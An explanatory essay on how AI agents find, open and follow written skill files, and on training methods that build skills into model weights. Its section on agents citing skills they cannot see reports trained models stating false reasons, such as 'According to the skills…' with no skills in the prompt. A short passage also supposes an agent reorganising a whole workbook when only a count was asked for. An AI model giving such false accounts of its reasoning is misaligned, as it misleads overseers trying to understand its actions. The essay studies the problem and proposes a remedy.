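Suppose the spreadsheet agent opens no skill in 8 percent of sessions, the wrong one in 2 percent and the right one in the other 90. The procedure has six rules, covering dates, duplicate customers, missing invoice numbers, foreign currency, column totals and when to stop and ask. If the agent follows each rule 97 percent of the time, independently of the others, the chance that a sheet comes out right is

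0.90 × 0.97⁶ ≈ 0.75

At 50 sheets a day, 12 or 13 would break a rule. If the agent always opened the right file, the success rate would rise to 83 percent. If it still missed the file in a tenth of sessions but followed each rule 99 percent of the time, the rate would be 85 percent. With both improvements, it would be 94 percent.

These rates are assumptions, and the calculation counts every session without the right file as a failure. A capable model may check the column totals without being told to. But many procedures have more than six rules. With 20 rules and the original rates, fewer than half of the sheets would be correct.

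### Why agents leave skills unopened

Vercel, the company behind the web framework Next.js, tested coding agents on features of Next.js 16 that were too new to be in the models' training data. *AGENTS.md outperforms skills in our agent evals* (2026) reports that the agents passed 53 percent of the tests without documentation and the same share with a skill containing it. In 56 percent of cases, they never opened the skill. When Vercel added an instruction to use it, the agents opened it more than 95 percent of the time and passed 79 percent of the tests.

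In the best setup, Vercel put an index of the documentation in AGENTS.md, a file that the agent program includes in every prompt. The agents passed every test.

The agents in the winning setup always had some text in the prompt, but they also had to open documentation files on demand. The text in the prompt gave them a much better guide to those files than the other agents had, with 8 KB of file names (roughly 2,000 tokens) and an instruction to prefer the documentation to what the model remembered from training. The result therefore supports keeping a detailed index in the prompt more than it supports pasting whole procedures there.

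Whether the agents opened the skill can't explain all of Vercel's results. They opened it in 44 percent of cases, yet the overall pass rate didn't improve. The wording of the added instruction also mattered. When instructed to open the skill first, the agent wrote one page correctly but missed a necessary change to the project's configuration. It got both right when instructed to explore the project first.

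Vercel doesn't name the model or give the number of tests. Its pass rates would all fit a suite of 19 tests (10 out of 19 is 53 percent and 15 out of 19 is 79 percent), in which case each test is worth about five percentage points. Vercel suggests that an unused skill may distract the agent, because one score fell from 63 to 58 percent, but a single test could account for that drop.

Most agents have more than one skill to choose from. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) found that GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini picked the right skill more than 90 percent of the time from libraries of up to 20, but only about 20 percent of the time from a library of 200. Both models are now old. Newer ones choose far better when that is all they have to do, but they still have trouble choosing a skill while working on a task.

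Liu and colleagues showed this with 82 tasks from the benchmark introduced in *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026). They always installed the skills that a task needed, along with as many as 1,000 irrelevant ones. Three open-weight models (GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax M2.5) attempted each task three times.

| Irrelevant skills added | Needed skills opened | Runs with no skill opened | Tasks solved at least once in three runs |
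|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.6% | 9.3% | 51.6% |
| 10 | 68.2% | 12.7% | 54.3% |
| 100 | 53.3% | 27.3% | 49.4% |
| 1,000 | 27.4% | 51.6% | 38.6% |

With no skills, the models solved about 29 percent of the tasks, so adding 1,000 irrelevant skills removed more than half of the benefit. Even with the largest library shown here, the agents opened an unneeded skill in only about 7 percent of runs. Mostly they worked on the task without opening any skill.

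The same models found 73.9 percent of the needed skills when they were given the full list, including the 1,000 irrelevant skills, and told only to choose. In a smaller experiment on ten tasks, Liu and colleagues replaced the irrelevant skills' names, descriptions and file locations with meaningless placeholders of about the same length. The share of needed skills that the models loaded rose from 18.6 to 63.9 percent, and replacing only the descriptions helped almost as much. The content of the irrelevant entries therefore mattered more than the length of the list, which at roughly 36,000 tokens was short by current standards.

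Liu and colleagues suggest that during a task, each description acts as a small standing instruction to open a file if a certain situation arises, and a thousand of these compete with the task. They infer this from the agents' behavior and didn't examine the models' internal processing. In one log that illustrates the competition, GLM-5 began a cruise-control task by listing three skills it would load, then opened only one of them and failed the task.

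More capable models also opened fewer of the skills they needed when many irrelevant ones were installed. On 37 of the tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 opened 81.3 percent of the needed skills with no irrelevant ones installed and 30.9 percent with 1,000. GPT-5.4 fell from 76.2 to 49.3 percent. But Opus 4.6 still solved 62.2 percent of the tasks with the irrelevant skills installed, compared with 64.9 percent without them, because it could often manage without the needed skill. A company that checked only whether the work was finished might not notice that its agent was failing to open many of the skills it needed. A capable model can make up for a missing skill when a task has a standard solution, but not when the task depends on a rule the company chose for itself.

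Agents have some trouble with smaller libraries too. When Han and colleagues gave agents between one and 30 skills, most of the drop in performance came as the number rose from one to ten, and almost all of it came from runs in which the agent didn't open any skills.

SkillsBench seems to contradict this, because Li and colleagues conclude that finding skills is usually not the bottleneck. But their agents had little to search through, because they had only the skills that experts had selected for each task and any that came with the agent program. An agent at work has whatever skills its users have installed.

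### What a skill adds once the agent can use it

SkillsBench is the largest test of whether written skills help. It has 87 tasks in eight fields, and an automatic check decides whether each attempt passes. Li and colleagues ran each of 18 combinations of model and agent program on every task six times, three with human-written skills and three without. The skills could contain expertise for a class of problems but not the answer to a particular task, and the instructions never told the agent which skill to use.

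The skills raised the average pass rate from 33.9 to 50.5 percent. Every combination of model and agent improved, by 4.1 to 25.7 points. GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's coding agent Codex went from 46.8 to 66.5 percent, and Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code went from 43.0 to 61.2. Natural science tasks gained 28.8 points, office tasks 12.6, software engineering 11.6 and mathematics 9.7. The gains in software engineering and mathematics were probably smaller because models have already learned a lot about both subjects. The study did not compare the skills with ordinary documentation of the same length, so some of the gain could come simply from having more relevant text in the prompt.

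Agents did worse when they wrote their own skills. In three of the setups, the agent wrote skills with a tool from Anthropic and then tried the task with only those skills. Pass rates were 8.1 to 11.5 points lower than with no skills. In some runs, the agent never found the files it had written. In others, writing them took effort away from the task, or the agent followed wrong advice that was stated confidently. This is a reason for caution about having agents leave notes for later models. But these agents wrote their skills before they had tried the task, and GEPA's success with revised prompts suggests that models write better instructions when they can learn from failed attempts.

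Human-written skills also lowered the average pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks. The biggest drop was 7.4 points, while the ten biggest gains averaged 67 points. A 7.4-point drop is four runs out of 54, which could be chance. But some of the harm may have been real, because the logs show that some skills prescribed a needlessly heavy method, replaced an approach that the model already did well, or led the agent to use software it couldn't debug.

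The amount of text also matters. Compact skills raised pass rates by 19.0 points and standard-length ones by 21.5, but the most exhaustive raised them by only 0.7. Pass rates rose by 18 to 19 points on tasks with up to three skills and by 10.1 on tasks with four or more. These comparisons involve different tasks, and harder tasks may come with longer instructions, so they don't prove that shortening a particular document would help.

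Han and colleagues directly tested whether agents follow skills, which a pass rate doesn't measure. They used 79 real skills and 177 tasks in Claude Code and Codex, and counted only requirements that a strong model would be unlikely to meet without reading the skill. In the table, "opened" is the share of runs in which the agent loaded the relevant skill, and "followed" is Compliance in those runs.

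| Model | Opened, Claude Code | Followed, Claude Code | Opened, Codex | Followed, Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.2% | 62.5% | 96.6% | 49.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.0% | 63.8% | 88.1% | 62.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 96.6% | 60.6% | 83.6% | 62.6% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 83.3% | 59.2% | 86.4% | 49.7% |
| Qwen3.6-Max | 44.6% | 59.0% | 68.4% | 30.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 33.7% | 57.6% | 70.6% | 52.9% |
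| GLM-5.1 | 32.4% | 63.8% | 70.6% | 59.9% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 32.4% | 58.8% | 65.0% | 57.1% |

In Claude Code, the best models opened the skill nearly every time but carried out only about three-fifths of the steps specific to it. GLM-5.1 followed skills as well as Opus 4.8 did, but opened them about a third as often. Models would probably score higher on an ordinary procedure, because they would do many of its steps anyway. Still, the main reason to write a skill is to cover the steps a model wouldn't do by itself.

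Half-following a skill may be worse than not having it. Han and colleagues took 779 runs in which the agent had opened the skill and compared each with a run by the same model on the same task without skills. The skill improved task completion when the SU score was above about 0.5 and reduced it when the score was lower. They argue that an agent can commit to a prescribed tool or format, fail to carry it through, and produce something worse than its own method would have. That could happen with the spreadsheet procedure if the agent merged duplicate customers but skipped the check on the totals. However, a run that goes badly for another reason, such as running out of time, would also get a low SU score and leave the task unfinished, so the comparison may exaggerate the harm.

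### Does a long context still cause rules to be lost?

One explanation for ignored instructions is that models handle long inputs badly, a problem known as context rot. In late 2025 this was easy to demonstrate with MRCR v2, a test in which a model must retrieve one of several very similar items hidden in a long conversation. R&D World reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 77 percent with 128,000 tokens and 26.3 percent with a million. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.6 brings one million token context window*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 18.5 percent at a million tokens, but Opus 4.6 scored 76 percent.

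Some newer models have nearly solved this test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the model scored 100 percent on the version with eight hidden items between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens, and 96.3 percent between 512,000 and a million. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 91.5 and 73.8 percent in those ranges. Newer models don't always score higher, though. The technology site allthings.how lists Claude Opus 4.7 at 32.2 percent for a million tokens, down from 78.3 percent for Opus 4.6.

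Reasoning across a long input is harder than finding one item in it. In the GraphWalks test, a model reads a long list of connections in a network and has to identify which points are reachable from a starting point in a given number of steps. With a million tokens of input, Claude Fable 5 scored 79.4 and Opus 4.8 scored 68.1, according to the reference site jc-aiwiki.

The spreadsheet session grows from 15,000 to about 65,000 tokens, plus 3,000 for the procedure. That length alone should rarely make a current model lose track of a rule. GPT-6 Astra could probably find any one of the company's 100 procedures on request, even with all of them in the prompt.

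MRCR v2 prompts specify which item to find, but in real work the spreadsheet agent has to realize for itself, halfway through merging two customers, that a rule applies. Liu and colleagues found a similar gap between choosing skills on request and opening them during a task, even though the list of skill descriptions was far shorter than the inputs in these long-context tests. High retrieval scores are therefore weak evidence that an agent will follow its skills.

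In very long sessions, the agent program may also condense the conversation and drop part of the procedure. OpenAI has introduced an experimental feature in Codex that lets GPT-6 Astra keep notes when its context fills up and search the earlier text. This could help an agent recover a rule that a summary left out, but only if the agent searches for it.

The newest models may also be better at loading and following skills than the models in the results above, which go only as far as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. For *SkillBuffBench*, Dong, Wei and colleagues (2026) plan to run 11 models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, in four agent programs. They will compare agents with no skill, agents with a skill that a person picked for the task, and agents that must choose from an installed library. As of November 2026, the benchmark had four tasks and no results.

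### Remedies that keep the skill in a file

The easiest remedy is to write a better name and description. Han and colleagues compared runs where the agent had to open a skill with runs where the skill's full text was already in the prompt. Supplying the text helped most for skills with abstract names, such as "moltbook-validator" or "tdd", and least for those whose names contained obvious keywords. This suggests that agents overlook skills with obscure names, although the researchers didn't test new names or descriptions for the same skills. The spreadsheet company's description should probably name the kinds of file and request its procedure covers, and mention requests it doesn't cover. But better wording for one skill won't stop the descriptions of hundreds of others from interfering.

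Putting a short index in every prompt worked well for Vercel. In a 20-call session on Claude Opus 5.5 with nothing cached at the start, a 2,000-token index costs about 1.8 cents, while the full spreadsheet procedure costs 2.6 cents. A company whose agent does little except clean spreadsheets may as well paste in the full procedure. An index makes more sense for much longer reference material that most sessions need.

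The agent program can also load the skill automatically, for instance whenever a user attaches a spreadsheet. In Han and colleagues' comparison, putting the full text in the prompt made agents much more likely to use the skill, especially those whose models often failed to open it. Among runs that used the skill with or without this forced loading, the loading made little difference to how well agents followed the skill.

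If the program attaches the procedure automatically and runs scripts that reliably standardize dates, convert currencies and check column totals, only three of the six rules still depend on the model, including judging whether two customers are the same and when to stop and ask. At the assumed 97 percent for each, the success rate rises from 75 to 91 percent.

Companies with large skill libraries can show the agent fewer skills. In the simplest version, a model reads the whole list and picks up to five skills, and the agent starts work seeing only those. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, with 1,000 irrelevant skills installed, this raised the share of tasks solved from 38.6 to 51.6 percent, almost exactly the share solved with no irrelevant skills. It also cut total token use per run from about 1.97 million to 547,000. With 10,000 irrelevant skills, a search program had to narrow the list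 before the model chose, and the agents solved 50.4 percent of tasks.

The extra step typically takes 19 seconds for a model reading 1,000 descriptions and 41 seconds for the combined method. It can also leave out a skill that becomes necessary later. If someone asks for a sales summary and the agent then discovers invoices in three currencies, the currency procedure may no longer be on its list. The survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) describes other ways to narrow a library, such as arranging skills in a hierarchy or recording which ones depend on each other, but notes that researchers haven't yet compared them under the same conditions. Deleting unused skills also narrows the library, without adding a step.

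Finally, developers can train a model to use skills in general. SkillCore gives some direct evidence that this works, since its larger model opened task-specific skills far more often when its training included sessions that used them. The wide gaps between models in Skill-Use also suggest that it works, but those models differ in many ways besides this kind of training. The agent program also affects how often a model opens skills. DeepSeek-V4-Pro opened them twice as often in Codex as in Claude Code.

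This training teaches the model to notice when a skill's description fits the task, open the file and follow it. That changes the model's weights, but it doesn't have to put any particular procedure into them. The company's own rules stay in SKILL.md, where people can still read, edit and delete them. A developer could encourage the model to rely on the file by training on many skills and changing their rules between attempts, so that the model scores well only if it follows the current text. The developer could easily check whether this worked by reversing a rule in a skill and seeing whether the agent's behavior changes.

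Training can also make a model use skills when it doesn't need them. Han and colleagues wrote 53 tasks that resembled a skill's subject but didn't need its procedure. Of the six models they tested, those that used skills best on relevant tasks tended to be worse at ignoring them on these. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 accounted for most of the cases on which the models disagreed. An agent that overuses skills might clean and reorganize a whole workbook when someone only wanted to know how many customers were in it. Training therefore needs examples in which the right choice is not to use a skill. It should also include skills with mistakes in them, because an agent that follows instructions faithfully will apply an outdated exchange rate if the skill contains one.

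## How agents perform after the skill text is taken away

Even when agents open the right skill, they often follow only part of it. A model that learned the procedure in training might do better. Several teams have trained agents on skills and then tested them without the text, and the trained agents usually beat the original ones by a wide margin. Whether this is evidence against keeping skills as text depends on whether the agents they were compared with could read the skill text during the test.

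### The comparison an experiment needs

Suppose the spreadsheet company trains a model on its cleaning procedure, removes SKILL.md, and sees the share of correct sheets rise from 40 to 85 percent. If the 40 percent is the original model's score without the procedure, the comparison shows only that training is better than giving the model no procedure. The company also needs to know how the original model scores with the procedure in its prompt, an option that costs two or three cents a session.

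Even that comparison can make training look better than it is. A training run includes hundreds of practice sheets, which teach the agent things that aren't in the procedure, such as how the company's tools respond to a bad command. An agent that kept the file could have learned the same things from the same practice. The fairest comparison is with a model that trained equally long with the procedure in view and still has it during the test.

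| If the trained agent without the text beats... | ...the company learns that |
|---|---|
| the original model without the text | training had some effect |
| the original model with the text | training works better than only writing the procedure down |
| a model that practiced equally but never saw the text | the procedure contributed to what the agent learned |
| a model that practiced equally and still has the text | the skill works better in the weights than in the prompt |

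The test must also include enough tasks to limit the effect of chance. Two of the studies below used 128 tasks for the online shop WebShop. With that many tasks, a success rate of 80 percent has a margin of error of about seven percentage points in either direction.

### Withdrawing the text during practice

SKILL0, a method designed to work with "zero" skills at inference, comes closest to the fairest comparison. For the household game ALFWorld, Lu and colleagues start with six skill files, one general and five for particular kinds of task. One rule for cooling tasks is that the agent must cool the object before putting it in its final place.

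Training has three equal stages, which allow at most six, three and zero files. Every ten training steps, the researchers remeasure how much each file raises the success rate and keep the most helpful, up to the limit. The files helped little at first, because the model hadn't learned to use them. Their benefit then grew, but later shrank toward zero as the model learned to manage without them.

*SkillRL* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also uses reinforcement learning, but leaves the skills in the prompt and revises them during training. SKILL0 takes its starting files from SkillRL's library. The table gives success rates for 7-billion-parameter models on ALFWorld and on Search-QA, seven sets of questions that an agent answers with a search engine.

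| Agent | Skill text during the test | ALFWorld | Search-QA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | No | 31.3% | 17.5% |
| Original model | Yes | 48.4% | 20.1% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning (GRPO), no skills | No | 81.8% | 41.9% |
| SKILL0 | No | 89.8% | 44.4% |
| SkillRL | Yes | 89.9% | 47.1% |

Most of the improvement over the original model comes from reinforcement learning, since GRPO reached 81.8 percent on ALFWorld without using skills. SKILL0 scored eight points higher, matching SkillRL, but scored 2.7 points lower than SkillRL on the search questions.

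However, these are two different agents, not one agent tested with and without its skill text. SkillRL uses a text-only model that was first trained to imitate demonstrations written by OpenAI's o3. Without that step, its ALFWorld score fell from 89.9 to 65.2 percent. SKILL0 uses a related model that also reads images, and it was trained without such demonstrations. On models with 3 billion parameters, SKILL0 scored 87.9 percent and SkillRL scored 82.4 percent, but for that test Lu and colleagues ran SkillRL without the demonstrations or the revisions to the skill library.

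Almost all of SKILL0's advantage in the search average comes from Bamboogle, one of the seven question sets, where the 7B model scored 66.9 percent and GRPO scored 37.6. On the other six sets, SKILL0 averages 40.6 percent, GRPO 42.7 and SkillRL 43.1. The skills may suit Bamboogle's questions, which take several searches to answer, but SKILL0 shows no similar gain on three other sets of that type.

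In control experiments with the 3B model on ALFWorld, Lu and colleagues varied the number of files allowed at each stage. They then tested every agent with and without the skill text.

| Files allowed in successive stages | Success with the text | Success without it |
|---|---|---|
| 6, 3, 0 (SKILL0) | 86.3% | 87.9% |
| 6, 6, 6 | 85.9% | 72.6% |
| 6, 4, 2, 1, 0 | 70.3% | 71.1% |
| 0, 0, 0 | not tested | 78.9% |

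The most relevant comparison for the spreadsheet company is the agent that always practiced with six files. With its files it scored 85.9 percent, two points below SKILL0 without any, so on this task the internalized skills worked about as well as the loaded ones. When that agent lost its files, its success at heating objects fell from 95.2 to 25.8 percent. On WebShop, the 7B SKILL0 agent also did about as well without the skill text as with it. It completed 74.2 percent of tasks without the text and 71.9 percent with it, a difference of three tasks out of 128.

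Lu and colleagues argue that removing skill files gradually keeps training stable, but on the slower, five-stage schedule the agent scored 71.1 percent, worse than an agent that never had any files. Either the schedule has a large effect or results vary widely between training runs. Until someone repeats the runs to find out which, a two-point lead is weak evidence of a real difference.

SKILL0 also saves tokens, partly by removing skills and partly through a separate technique, in which the agent program draws the history and the skills as an image that the model reads with fewer tokens. The 3B agent used about 380 tokens of context per step on ALFWorld, compared with 2,210 for SkillRL. AgentOCR, which uses such images but has no skills, also needed 380 tokens. A text-only agent without skills needed 1,020, so images account for at least a third of the saving. The program draws a new image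 as the history grows, and a prompt cache can't reuse the old one, so the difference in cost between SKILL0 and an agent with cached skill text is probably smaller than the token counts suggest.

### Skills that the agent writes for itself

SKILL0 needs someone to supply good skill files at the start. *SIRI* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) has the agent write its own, which also makes it possible to test whether each skill is worth training into the weights.

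The agent first practices without skills until it has succeeded about 100 times. The model then summarizes some of its successful attempts as short skills, each with a condition, a strategy and a few steps. One WebShop skill tells it to select every required option on a product page, check that the price is still within the limit, and then buy. The agent attempts each task several times, half of them with relevant skills in the prompt and half without. For a group of attempts at one task, the benefit is

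Δ = average reward with the skills − average reward without them

and the running estimate u of a skill's value becomes αu + (1 − α)Δ, where α sets how slowly the estimate changes. Skills whose value stays positive become active, and the method retires those that keep lowering the reward.

In the last phase, the model learns to take the same actions without seeing the skills. It copies the actions, but not the reasoning before them, and only from attempts where skills raised the reward. It gives more weight to actions that led to better results than the alternatives. After training, the developers delete the skill library.

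With a 7B model, SIRI completed 93.0 percent of ALFWorld tasks and 81.3 percent of WebShop tasks. GiGPO, the reinforcement learning method it builds on, completed 90.8 and 72.8 percent without skills. The improvement is about three tasks out of 128 on ALFWorld but about 11 on WebShop, where a 1.5B model improved by a similar amount.

He and colleagues also tested the WebShop agent just before the last phase. It completed 80.5 percent of tasks with its skills in the prompt and 71.9 percent without them. The finished agent completed 81.3 percent without the skill text, one task more than the earlier agent completed with it. This is strong evidence that the last phase moved the benefit of the skills into the weights. It is weak evidence that skills work better in the weights than in the prompt, because the finished agent had also trained for longer. The earlier agent might have improved as well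 if it had kept its skills and continued to train.

These results all come from a single random seed. Training took 39 hours on eight Nvidia A100 chips for ALFWorld and 18 hours for WebShop. The agent that used skills written by Google's Gemini 3 Flash improved faster early on, but the agent that wrote its own skills had nearly caught up by the end.

### Deleting the text from real sessions

Reinforcement learning needs a simulator in which an agent can fail thousands of times. Few companies have one, but many have records of past work. Liu and colleagues used such records to train models by imitation for *SkillCore*, which divides skills between a model's weights and files.

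Of the sessions the researchers collected, 3.2 percent, or 108,514, used a skill. The researchers selected 44,960 of these, and Claude Opus 4.8 picked out the successful sessions that used broadly reusable skills.

Claude then marked the command that opened the skill, the text it returned, any remark announcing the skill, and any later use of the skill's files. Software deleted these passages, and Claude rewrote the surrounding text where a passage was mixed with it. Further checks removed sessions that had lost some of the real work or no longer made sense. This left 10,037 sessions in which the agent appears to know what to do without having read it anywhere.

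The main test has 348 tasks taken from real sessions. Each model receives a session up to the point where the original agent opened a skill, and must continue without that skill for at most three rounds. The test replays tool results from the original session instead of running the model's commands. Claude Opus 4.8 compares the continuation with one from the untrained model and scores both from 1 to 5.

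Liu and colleagues report in their abstract that their method produces gains of 54.4 percent for an 8B model and 24.8 percent for a 72B model, and that it preserves the use of task-specific skills. No single model did both, because the large gains came from models trained only to internalize skills, and those models largely stopped opening the skills they still needed. A second test, with 228 tasks, measured this by whether the model's next action was to open a skill.

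| Model and training | Opened a skill when it needed one | Gain in average score |
|---|---|---|
| 8B, original | 50.0% | |
| 8B, trained only to internalize | 13.2% | 54.4% |
| 8B, balanced recipe | 52.6% | 42.8% |
| 72B, original | 65.4% | |
| 72B, trained only to internalize | 7.0% | 16.0% |
| 72B, the same with twice the data | not reported | 24.8% |
| 72B, balanced recipe | 65.8% | 7.3% |

The balanced recipe adds one unedited session, with its skill text intact, for every four edited ones. This got the models to resume opening skills but reduced the gain, by more than half for the larger model. One unedited session for every ten edited ones may suit the larger model better, since at that ratio it opened skills in 60.1 percent of cases and kept the full 0.45-point gain it had achieved with edited sessions alone.

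A gain of 54.4 percent means that the average score rose from about 2.3 to 3.5 out of 5, not that the model finished 54 percent more tasks. The judge was also somewhat inconsistent. The published gains imply that the original 8B model's answers averaged about 2.3 when the judge saw them beside the best-trained model's answers, but about 2.6 beside a weaker model's. Because the study used the same answer from each model every time a task was judged, the rival answer probably influenced the score, which would exaggerate the larger gains.

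Neither model in the main test had the skill text, so the study shows that training helps when a skill is missing, but not whether it is as good as opening the file. A control experiment kept the skill text in the same training sessions, and the 8B model improved by only 16.4 percent, while the 72B model got worse by 11.7 percent. But those models were also tested without the text, after learning to rely on it. The 8B model tried to open a skill in 44.5 percent of cases and the 72B model in 59.5 percent. The study didn't measure how well they would have done if the skill had opened.

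It is also unclear how far the models learned particular procedures. For skills that appeared nowhere in the final training data, the judge preferred the internalize-only 8B model's answer in 82.2 percent of cases, almost the same as its overall rate of 82.8 percent. The reusable procedures may overlap so much that learning some teaches the others, or the model may have learned from good sessions how to keep working without help. Either would be useful to users, but only the first would ordinarily count as internalizing a skill.

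### Agents that cite a skill they cannot see

After the skill text is removed from training data, the agent's responses can still refer to it. *Context-Grounded Skill Internalization*, by Liu and colleagues, gives an example from ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the agent must work out the rule that transforms one colored grid into another. An agent with a skill in its prompt wrote that a file called solve.py didn't exist and that, "According to the task guidance, I need to create it." That was true when the agent wrote it, but if a trainer deletes the skill and keeps the sentence, the model learns to cite guidance that isn't there.

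The researchers tested this common method of context distillation on Qwen models with 4 and 9 billion parameters. They trained each model on its own successful attempts made with a skill, after removing the skill from the prompt. Between 18 and 75 percent of those attempts still mentioned the skill. After training, the models mentioned missing skills in 12.2 to 46.0 percent of test runs. One model began a household task with "According to the skills, I should first locate the desklamp," though its prompt contained no skills.

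Looking for the lamp was the right thing to do, so the mistake doesn't show up in the success rate. But the agent gives a false reason, and anyone who reads its reasoning to learn why it acted will search for instructions that don't exist. At the spreadsheet company, an agent might write that it merged two customers "as the procedure requires" months after the company had changed the procedure.

Asking the model not to mention the skill while it produced the training examples raised the share of attempts that referred to it from 38.9 to 51.9 percent, partly because the model began to cite the instruction itself. After 60 updates of further reinforcement learning, models trained by the common recipe still referred to the skill at 69 to 86 percent of their earlier rate, presumably because the reward depended only on finishing the task.

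The proposed remedy finds the offending sentences before training. For each token y in a sentence, a program computes

Δ = log p(y | with the skill) − log p(y | without the skill)

where p is the original model's probability of writing that token after the same preceding text. The phrase "according to the skill" becomes much less likely once the skill is gone, so its Δ is large. A sensible plan taken from the skill can have a large Δ too, and the model should learn that plan. The detector therefore also uses the model's internal representation of the sentence, which helps it tell a citation from a plan.

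The trainer can either have another model rewrite the sentences the detector finds or leave them in place and exclude them from the training loss. Excluding them reduced the false references by 72.5 to 94.6 percent, with no statistically detectable change in task success. For the 4B model on WebShop, the rate fell from 46.0 to 3.4 percent. This involved excluding only 1.2 percent of the tokens, and excluding the same number of randomly chosen sentences had no such effect. The method worked least well for the 9B model on ARC-AGI-1, where 10.25 percent of runs still cited missing guidance.

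This fault mainly affects methods that copy reasoning written with the skill text present. SIRI copies only actions, which should avoid most of it, and SkillCore deletes remarks that announce a skill. SKILL0 trains the model without the skill text in the last stage. When Liu and colleagues reran SKILL0, the model cited missing guidance in only 2.9 percent of runs.

### How much did the skill contribute?

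In the same experiments, Liu and colleagues made one of the comparisons that SkillCore lacks. They tested the original models with the skill text in the prompt and the trained models without it, on the same tasks. The last column gives the results for training that skips the false references.

| Test and model | Original, no text | Original, with text | Trained, no text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld, 4B | 39.4% | 67.5% | 85.0% |
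| ALFWorld, 9B | 48.2% | 65.3% | 85.8% |
| WebShop, 4B | 6.8% | 30.2% | 41.6% |
| WebShop, 9B | 6.6% | 30.6% | 47.0% |
| ARC-AGI-1, 4B | 2.0% | 13.3% | 16.8% |
| ARC-AGI-1, 9B | 7.0% | 32.5% | 29.5% |

Training the model worked better than giving it the skill text in five of the six cases, and the text was slightly ahead for the larger model on the grid puzzles. The models could improve by training on their own attempts because the researchers kept only the successful ones. On ALFWorld, the 4B model succeeded in 1,213 of 1,920 training tasks, and training on those alone taught it which of its behaviors worked.

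An agent that kept the text could benefit from the same selection. Liu and colleagues trained models with the skill left in the prompt but tested them only without it. On ALFWorld, the 4B version scored 76.3 percent without the text. Its score with the text might be above or below 85.0 percent, and knowing it would help more in deciding where to keep the skill than any other result in the study.

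The skill improved the training data. The 4B model originally scored 39.4 percent on ALFWorld, and training it on 773 of its own successes without a skill raised its score to 54.7 percent. When it was trained instead on the same number of successes achieved with the skill, with the skill text removed from the data, it reached 82.5 percent. Practice alone therefore explains only about a third of this larger improvement.

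With reinforcement learning, the skill text mattered much less. In the rerun by Liu and colleagues, ordinary GRPO without any skills reached 92.0 percent on ALFWorld after 5.7 hours of training, while SKILL0 reached 81.0 percent after 19.1 hours. This result contradicts Lu and colleagues' argument that a model without skill text has too little guidance to discover a long procedure. One likely reason is that the newer 4B model in the rerun solved 39 percent of the tasks before training, so it had plenty of successes to learn from. The 3B model in the original SKILL0 experiments started at about 15 percent.

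The rerun also weakens the case for Skill-SD, a related method. In *Skill-SD*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give skills only to a teacher copy of the model, which scores each token the student writes without them. With a 4B model, they reported 64.9 percent on AppWorld, where agents operate simulated phone apps, and 62.5 percent on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban. Those scores are 14.0 and 10.9 points above GRPO. On ALFWorld, however, Liu and colleagues measured 88.3 percent for Skill-SD, 3.7 points below GRPO.

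These results come from reruns by a rival team, Liu and colleagues, who trained each method once. They moved SKILL0 to different training software and gave Skill-SD a fixed set of skills, although the original method keeps writing new ones. It may work better to imitate skilled attempts first and then practice without the text. This combination reached 96.4 percent in 5.9 hours, 4.4 points above GRPO alone, or 12 more tasks out of 274.

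*Agent Skill Evaluation and Evolution* (2026), a survey, identifies a similar problem in methods that improve skills through reinforcement learning. The reward measures only whether the agent finished the task, so a higher score may come from better skills or from a better model. LatentSkill's comparison between adapters and skill text has this problem too, because the adapters were trained partly on successful attempts by o3, while the agent using skill text received no such training.

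### From small models to frontier models

There is fairly good evidence that training can replace the skill text for small open models on narrow, repetitive tasks. SKILL0 and SIRI each produced an agent that did about as well without the skill text as a closely matched agent did with it. A company that runs a 7B model on its own hardware, for one job whose results can be checked automatically, has good reason to try this.

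The evidence doesn't cover the models that most agents use. All of the models trained in these studies have 9 billion parameters or fewer, except SkillCore's 72B model, which was never compared with a model that had the skill text in its prompt. Small models often use written skills poorly, so training can easily outperform prompting. The 7B model in the SKILL0 study reached only 48.4 percent on ALFWorld with the skills in its prompt. Gemini 3 Flash scored 85.2 percent in the SIRI study with no skills and no special training, so a stronger model has much less to gain on this game from either training or skill text.

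Harder tests would leave more room for a difference. On SkillsBench, written skills helped even GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but none of the studies here trained a model of that class on such skills and then took the text away. Outside researchers can't change the weights of those two models, but they could run the experiment on a large open model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro. They would train one copy to work without the text and another to work with it, give both equal practice, and test each copy with and without the text. If the true success rates were 85 and 87 percent, they would need about 5,000 tasks per copy to detect the difference reliably, or fewer if both copies attempted the same tasks. They would also have to repeat the training several times.

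The tasks would have to include rules that a model couldn't guess. In ALFWorld, an agent can learn by trial and error that it must cool an apple before putting it away, because the game rewards it only if it does. But an agent would learn to merge duplicate customers under the older account number only if the training examples followed that rule or the scoring program checked it. The same is true of the instruction to stop and ask someone, which an agent can ignore on many sheets and still produce a correct result. These benchmarks measure whether the agent finished the job, while a company with a written procedure often cares about how the agent did it.

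## How learning from context and learning from fine-tuning generalize

A written procedure can't cover every spreadsheet. Suppose a sheet lists the same customer twice, once in euros and once in dollars. The spreadsheet agent then has to combine its rules for duplicate customers and foreign currency. If someone later asks why account 4471 has disappeared, the agent has to reason backward from the result to the rule. How well it handles these tasks may depend on whether it learned the procedure by reading it in context or through fine-tuning.

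To compare learning from context with fine-tuning, researchers give a model the same information either in its prompt or as training data, then ask about things the information implies but doesn't state. They usually invent the information, because otherwise the model might already know the answers.

### Invented facts

In *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025), Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues compared how the two kinds of learning generalize in Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2024. In most of their tests, they counted an answer as correct if the model gave it a higher probability than the listed wrong answers.

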